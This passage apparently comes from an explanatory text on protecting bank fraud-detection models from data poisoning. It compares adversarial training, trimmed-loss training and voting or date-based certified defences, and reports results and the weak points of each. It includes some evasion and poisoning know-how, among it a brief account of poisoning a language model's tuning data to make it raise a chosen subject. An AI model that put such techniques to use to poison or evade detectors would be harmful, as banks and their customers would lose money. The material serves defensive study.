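A thief can copy a customer's usual amounts and hours, but the stolen money has to go to a different account, and the login usually comes from a different connection. Paladini and colleagues built their defence on this. Each time the bank retrains, it makes its own stealthy frauds out of honest payments:

1. The bank trains its usual model on the current data, including any artificial frauds from earlier rounds.
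2. It picks random transfers made since the last retraining. It keeps each amount and time but changes the beneficiary's account and country, the internet address, the network, the session and the SMS confirmation. It then recomputes the aggregated features and scores the altered transfer. If the model flags it, the bank throws it away.
3. The bank puts the altered transfers that the model missed into the training data in place of the originals and labels them as fraud.
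4. It trains the final model on the result.

In one example from the paper, a customer sends €3,100 to an Italian account at 18:03. In the altered copy, the same amount goes to a Spanish account at the same time, but over a different network and without SMS confirmation. From many such copies, the model learns to treat a transfer to a new beneficiary over an unfamiliar connection as suspicious, even when the amount and hour are ordinary.

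The bank also simulates repeated fraud against the same customers by altering more of their payments. For each changed field, it either draws a new value or reuses the one from that customer's previous artificial fraud. When it computes the features, it counts the earlier artificial frauds as accepted payments, because a real system would do the same with an undetected theft.

The defence prevents false labels by catching the first theft, but it does not correct those already in the data.

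### Results by detector

The table shows how much the simulated thief still stole from 30 customers over two months, averaged over three strategies. The brackets show the change from the undefended model. Paladini and colleagues chose the share of artificial frauds separately for each detector and ruled out any setting that more than doubled that detector's false positives.

| Detector | Artificial share of fraud examples | No knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
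|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 10% | €1,000 (−99%) | €0 (−100%) | €102,000 (−76%) |
| Random forest | 30% | €4,000 (−93%) | €14,000 (−83%) | €89,000 (−70%) |
| Support vector machine | 50% | €25,000 (−91%) | €36,000 (−86%) | €247,000 (−73%) |
| Logistic regression | 40% | €63,000 (−75%) | €87,000 (−72%) | €295,000 (−56%) |
| Neural network | 20% | €114,000 (−57%) | €97,000 (−65%) | €326,000 (−35%) |
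| Active learning | 20% | €49,000 (−6%) | €25,000 (−56%) | €207,000 (−24%) |

The defence helped boosted trees the most, with the fewest artificial frauds, and helped active learning the least. The paper's introduction gives 31.89% as the smallest reduction in theft among the less successful cases, but the detailed results show that figure as an increase. In that case, a cautious thief with no knowledge took €61,491 instead of €46,622 against active learning. With weekly retraining, thefts against active learning rose by up to 38.70%. For the other five detectors, the defence cut thefts by 45% to 100% whenever the thief had no or partial knowledge.

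With the defence, the detectors took about three days on average to catch a theft, well before the first retraining. Thieves who got past the first check sometimes did better than they had without the defence. Against the support vector machine, a greedy thief with partial knowledge increased the weekly takings by 256% on average, compared with 83% without the defence, although the total taken fell by 68%. Paladini and colleagues take the larger increase as a sign that a successful first theft still poisons the model. The evidence is weak because only one or two of the 30 customers per run were still unprotected by the end.

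### The price in false alarms

An honest customer's payment to a Spanish hotel from a new phone looks much like one of the artificial frauds. The defence raised false positives by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the detector. It mostly preserved recall on ordinary frauds, except with the support vector machine and active learning.

The last two months of the bank's data contain about 170,000 transfers. At a false positive rate of 5%, undefended boosted trees would raise about 8,500 false alarms on them, and the defence would add between 1,100 and 7,000 more. The defence saved about €185,000 when the thief had no knowledge, or between €26 and €164 per extra false alarm, which is probably more than a phone call costs. But the bank has to deal with the extra alarms every month, and the defence saves this money only if a thief of this kind attacks.

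More false alarms might also explain part of the benefit, since the undefended detectors that flagged more honest payments lost less money. Paladini and colleagues didn't compare the defended models with ordinary ones whose thresholds gave the same number of false alarms. Still, the extra alarms can't fully explain the benefit for boosted trees. Even after the largest possible rise, the defended trees' false positive rate would be about 9.2%. Undefended active learning had a rate of 9.4% and lost €53,000, compared with €1,000 for the defended trees.

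### What the bank has to know beforehand

The defence assumes that the training data contain no undetected thefts before the attack begins. This was reasonable in the experiment because experts had inspected the legitimate transfers by hand. Few banks could inspect all their payments this way, and an inspection would still miss many unreported scams. If many undetected thefts are already labelled legitimate in the training data, they conflict with the artificial frauds, and the model learns less from those frauds.

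The bank also has to guess correctly which details a thief can't imitate. In the simulations, the thief's payments and the artificial frauds both had random beneficiaries and connection details, so the test favoured the defence. A thief with the victim's cookies and a connection in the victim's town would change fewer fields. In an authorised push payment scam, the customer pays from their own phone, and often only the beneficiary is unusual.

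Even the thief with full knowledge used the same attack as before. Paladini and colleagues leave for future work any attacks redesigned to get round the defence, so the last column of the table doesn't show the worst case.

### Other defences on bank transfers

Paladini and colleagues ran the same attack against two existing kinds of defence. One was an anomaly filter like the one Paudice and colleagues proposed, tested with two detectors. The filter changed the amount stolen by between −32% and +46%, depending on the model and the thief's knowledge, with no consistent benefit. Paladini and colleagues attribute the swings to the choice of victims. Swings this large make the 6% improvement for active learning meaningless, but they are too small to explain the large gains for boosted trees and the random forest.

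The other method was standard *adversarial training*, which was applicable only to the neural network. It shifts the model's numerical inputs slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered inputs with their correct labels. With this training, the thief stole 13% more with no knowledge, 4% less with partial knowledge and 6% less with full knowledge. A probable reason is that the training alters every input slightly, including aggregated features, while a real theft leaves the amount and time looking normal and changes the beneficiary completely.

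In FraudBench's evasion tests, by contrast, adversarial training was the strongest defence that Zeng and colleagues tried. They trained the network on small shifts of the same kind and size as those in the attack. Both studies suggest that training on examples of an attack protects mainly against that attack.

A later thesis from the Politecnico di Milano compared six defences against two poisoning attacks, again on transfers from an Italian bank. The best defence against the first attack, a "hardened" neural network, reduced the amount stolen by 28% on average and 47% at most. A defence called Rad-X reduced the amount stolen in the second attack by 96% when the thief had no knowledge and almost 100% when the thief had partial knowledge, but by only 13% when the thief had full knowledge.

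The thesis agrees with Paladini and colleagues that success depends heavily on the attack and on what the thief knows. But its abstract doesn't state whether the six defences include theirs, so it can't confirm the near-complete protection of boosted trees. If they do, the 28% result would be sobering.

### Training without the worst-fitting records

*Trimmed-loss training* needs no examples of the attack. The bank decides in advance how many records, m, it will trust. Training then looks for the model θ and the set S of m records that fit each other best:

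minimise L(S, θ) by choosing both θ and S.

One defense is to fit a model to all the records, drop those it fits worst, refit it to the rest, and repeat until the selection stops changing. This relies on false records not fitting the pattern in the genuine majority. Jagielski and colleagues developed a version for models that predict quantities, such as prices.

Dropping the records with the largest errors can remove real frauds, because these are often the records that disagree with the model. In the earlier example, 700 planted payments lowered a group's fraud rate to 50 in 1,700, or 2.94%. If the model predicts that rate for every payment in the group, the squared error is (1 − 0.0294)² ≈ 0.94 for each fraud and 0.0294² ≈ 0.0009 for each legitimate payment. Dropping the worst 3% of the group, or 51 records, would therefore remove every fraud and keep at least 699 of the planted payments.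 The group's fraud rate would fall to zero, which helps the attacker.

A bank could exempt frauds from trimming, but then the program would mostly drop honest payments that resemble fraud, and false alarms would rise. Paladini and colleagues also considered trimming a poor fit, because thefts that imitate the victim don't stand out and barely affect the model's overall performance. They didn't test it, so how much it would worsen fraud detection is unknown.

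### A vote among 101 models

Levine and Feizi's method, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), guarantees a limit on the effect of poisoned records without having to recognise them. A fixed rule assigns each record to one of, for example, 101 parts by turning the record into a number, dividing it by 101 and taking the remainder. The bank trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every new payment.

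*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) argues that an attacker who adds or deletes one record can change at most one model's vote, because each record belongs to only one part of the training data. Each changed vote narrows the gap between the winner and the loser by two. If 80 models call a payment fraudulent and 21 call it legitimate, an attacker would have to add or delete at least 30 records to reverse the result.

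| Records added or deleted | Votes for fraud, at worst | Votes for legitimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 21 | Block |
| 29 | 51 | 50 | Block |
| 30 | 50 | 51 | Allow |

For an odd number of models and two possible answers, the number of changes that the decision is certain to survive is

(votes for the winner − votes for the loser − 1) / 2.

Training must produce the same model every time it runs on the same records, or that model's vote could change by chance. Editing a record counts as deleting one and adding another, which can affect two parts of the training data, so a guarantee that covers 29 added or deleted records covers only 14 edits. If the rule that assigns records to parts ignores their labels, as in *Run-Off Election* (2023), a record with a flipped label stays in the same part, and the guarantee covers 29 flipped labels.

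*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would have no effect on a clean model. However, the guarantee is only that the decision stays the same, whether or not it is correct, so it applies equally if 80 models wrongly accept a theft.

### Too few frauds to divide

Ten million card payments contain about 1,500 frauds, so splitting them among 101 models would leave each model about 15 frauds to learn from. In the group of 1,000 payments with 50 frauds, each part would receive about ten payments, and about 61% of the parts would receive none of the group's frauds. If each model used only the group's fraud rate in its own part, about 61 would vote to allow such payments and 40 to block them. The majority would therefore allow these payments even without an attack, while a single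 model trained on all the data would block them. Real models also learn from frauds in similar groups, so the loss in detection should be smaller, but nobody seems to have measured it on fraud data.

A bank could require fewer votes to block a payment, say 30. The attacker would then have to change 11 votes to unblock the group, but the lower limit would also block more payments from honest customers.

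Using more models would allow a larger guarantee but leave each with even less data. To guarantee a decision against 700 planted payments, a bank would need at least 1,401 models that all agreed, and each would be trained on about one fraud. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), voting defences rest on the assumption that poisoned records are few compared with the whole dataset. Seven hundred planted payments in ten million meet that assumption but are still far more than 101 models can guarantee against.

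A better voting rule is unlikely to solve this problem. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting comes close to the best possible protection on large datasets, if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible. *Run-Off Election* adds a second round between the two leading answers, which can't help when "fraud" and "legitimate" are the only answers. Models pretrained on unlabelled payments might help more, because some can learn from few examples of fraud, but an attacker who poisoned the pretraining data could affect all 101 models at once.

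A vote can protect better in practice than it guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that altered 10% of the data used to tune a language model, to make it bring up a chosen subject. For one subject, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote of 20 models. With that much poison, nearly every part of the data must have contained some, so the worst-case guarantee would have been useless.

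A bank could also estimate how many labels an attacker would have to flip to change one decision of its existing model, without splitting the data. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies this for simple linear models, using the example of a loan applicant who poisons the lender's data. It proves that finding the exact number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and it offers approximations. An approximation that is too high would make a decision look safer than it is.

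### When one payment changes many records

The guarantee applies to a number of altered rows in the training table, and one payment can alter many rows when features are aggregated. Suppose a thief sends one payment from an account whose owner makes 11 more payments in the next 30 days. The theft adds one row and changes the 30-day total in the rows for the other 11 payments. If the rule assigns rows to parts by payment number, these 12 rows may be in 12 different parts, so one theft can change 12 votes. The guarantee of 29 altered rows then covers only two such thefts.

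The problem is worse if the rule that assigns rows to parts uses all of a row's contents, including the totals. Each of the 11 changed rows can then move from one part to another, so the theft may affect 23 parts, and the guarantee covers only one theft.

Assigning all of a customer's payments to the same part largely fixes this. The aggregated features in the Italian experiments depend only on the same customer's payments, so all the changes a theft makes to the table would stay in one part. The guarantee would then cover 29 customers, however many payments each makes. A fraudster who sent 700 harmless payments from ten accounts could change at most ten votes.

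The simulated thief attacked 30 customers, one more than that. However, if the bank keeps the rule secret, the chance that all 30 land in different parts is below 1%. An attacker with hundreds of accounts could still overwhelm the vote.

Features that combine several customers' payments break the guarantee again. If the model uses the number of people who paid a certain account in the past month, one planted payment to that account changes the rows of all its other payers. Any step that the 101 models share, such as scaling the amounts using values computed from the whole table, also breaks the guarantee.

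Splitting by customer also doesn't protect the customer history used to score a payment. The proof treats that payment's features as fixed. If a thief has already raised the customer's usual range with three accepted thefts, those features have changed, and all 101 models receive the altered values.

Retraining also causes a problem for certificates, because most assume an attacker who changes the data only once, before training. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, point out that an attacker who watches the model learn and reacts can do much more damage, and they develop ways to calculate limits on that damage. At a bank, a poisoned model can also miss frauds committed by other people. If nobody reports these frauds, they enter the next set of training data labeled as legitimate, and those false labels don't count as the attacker's records.

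### Guarantees based on dates

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit an attack by time instead of by number of records. They limit its *earliness* (how long before the end of data collection it started) and its *duration* (how long it lasted). Within those limits, the attacker may add or remove any number of records but can't choose their dates.

One defence is for the bank to train a new model each month, keep the old ones and take a vote among the most recent. A model trained before an attack began can't be affected by it. Suppose 24 monthly models vote on a payment, 20 for fraud and 4 for legitimate. If the attack began in the last seven months, it can have changed at most seven votes, however many records the attacker planted, so fraud still wins by at least 13 to 11.

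Wang and Feizi tested this by classifying 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 models, each trained on one month of headlines, they could guarantee the answers for a sizable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, but the baseline accuracy was only 54.09%.

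The effect of old data depended on the category. Training a single model on twelve months of data instead of one lowered accuracy from 59% to 26% for world news but raised it from 52% to 62% for travel. Types of fraud may differ in the same way, with some changing every few weeks and others hardly at all.

Dated payments have an important advantage for this method because the bank sets the time stamps itself. Aggregated features do not weaken the earliness guarantee, since a planted payment affects only later rows. False labels that result from a poisoned model's decisions also affect only later rows. The duration guarantee is weaker. A theft on 31 January still affects 30-day totals in February, so the bank has to add a month to the attack's length, and a feature such as "has paid this beneficiary before" can carry the effect indefinitely.

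The method is less suitable for purchased records because it assumes an attacker can't backdate them. Prosecutors said the ring in Suffolk County backdated its credit records by years. A bank could instead date purchased records by when they arrive. It should also date labels by arrival, because a false dispute filed in June can concern a payment made in March.

In Amekoe and colleagues' study of new beneficiary accounts, the last three monthly models combined scored about 12% lower than one model trained on three months together. This is the closest evidence from fraud data of how much performance is lost by splitting the training data. The study had no attacker and combined only three models, so the loss could be larger with a vote of 24.

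The guarantee also makes the bank slow to detect new fraud. If a scam appears this month and the older models all classify it as legitimate, the bank will keep allowing it until 13 of the 24 models have been trained on it, which takes more than a year. With six models, the delay is four months, but even a unanimous vote is then safe only against attacks that began in the last two months.

A bank could partly avoid this by also blocking any payment that its newest model flags. The bank would still react to new scams, and poisoning the newest model couldn't unblock a payment that the vote blocks. This would cause more false alarms, though, and an attacker with enough false disputes could still get an honest shop's customers blocked.
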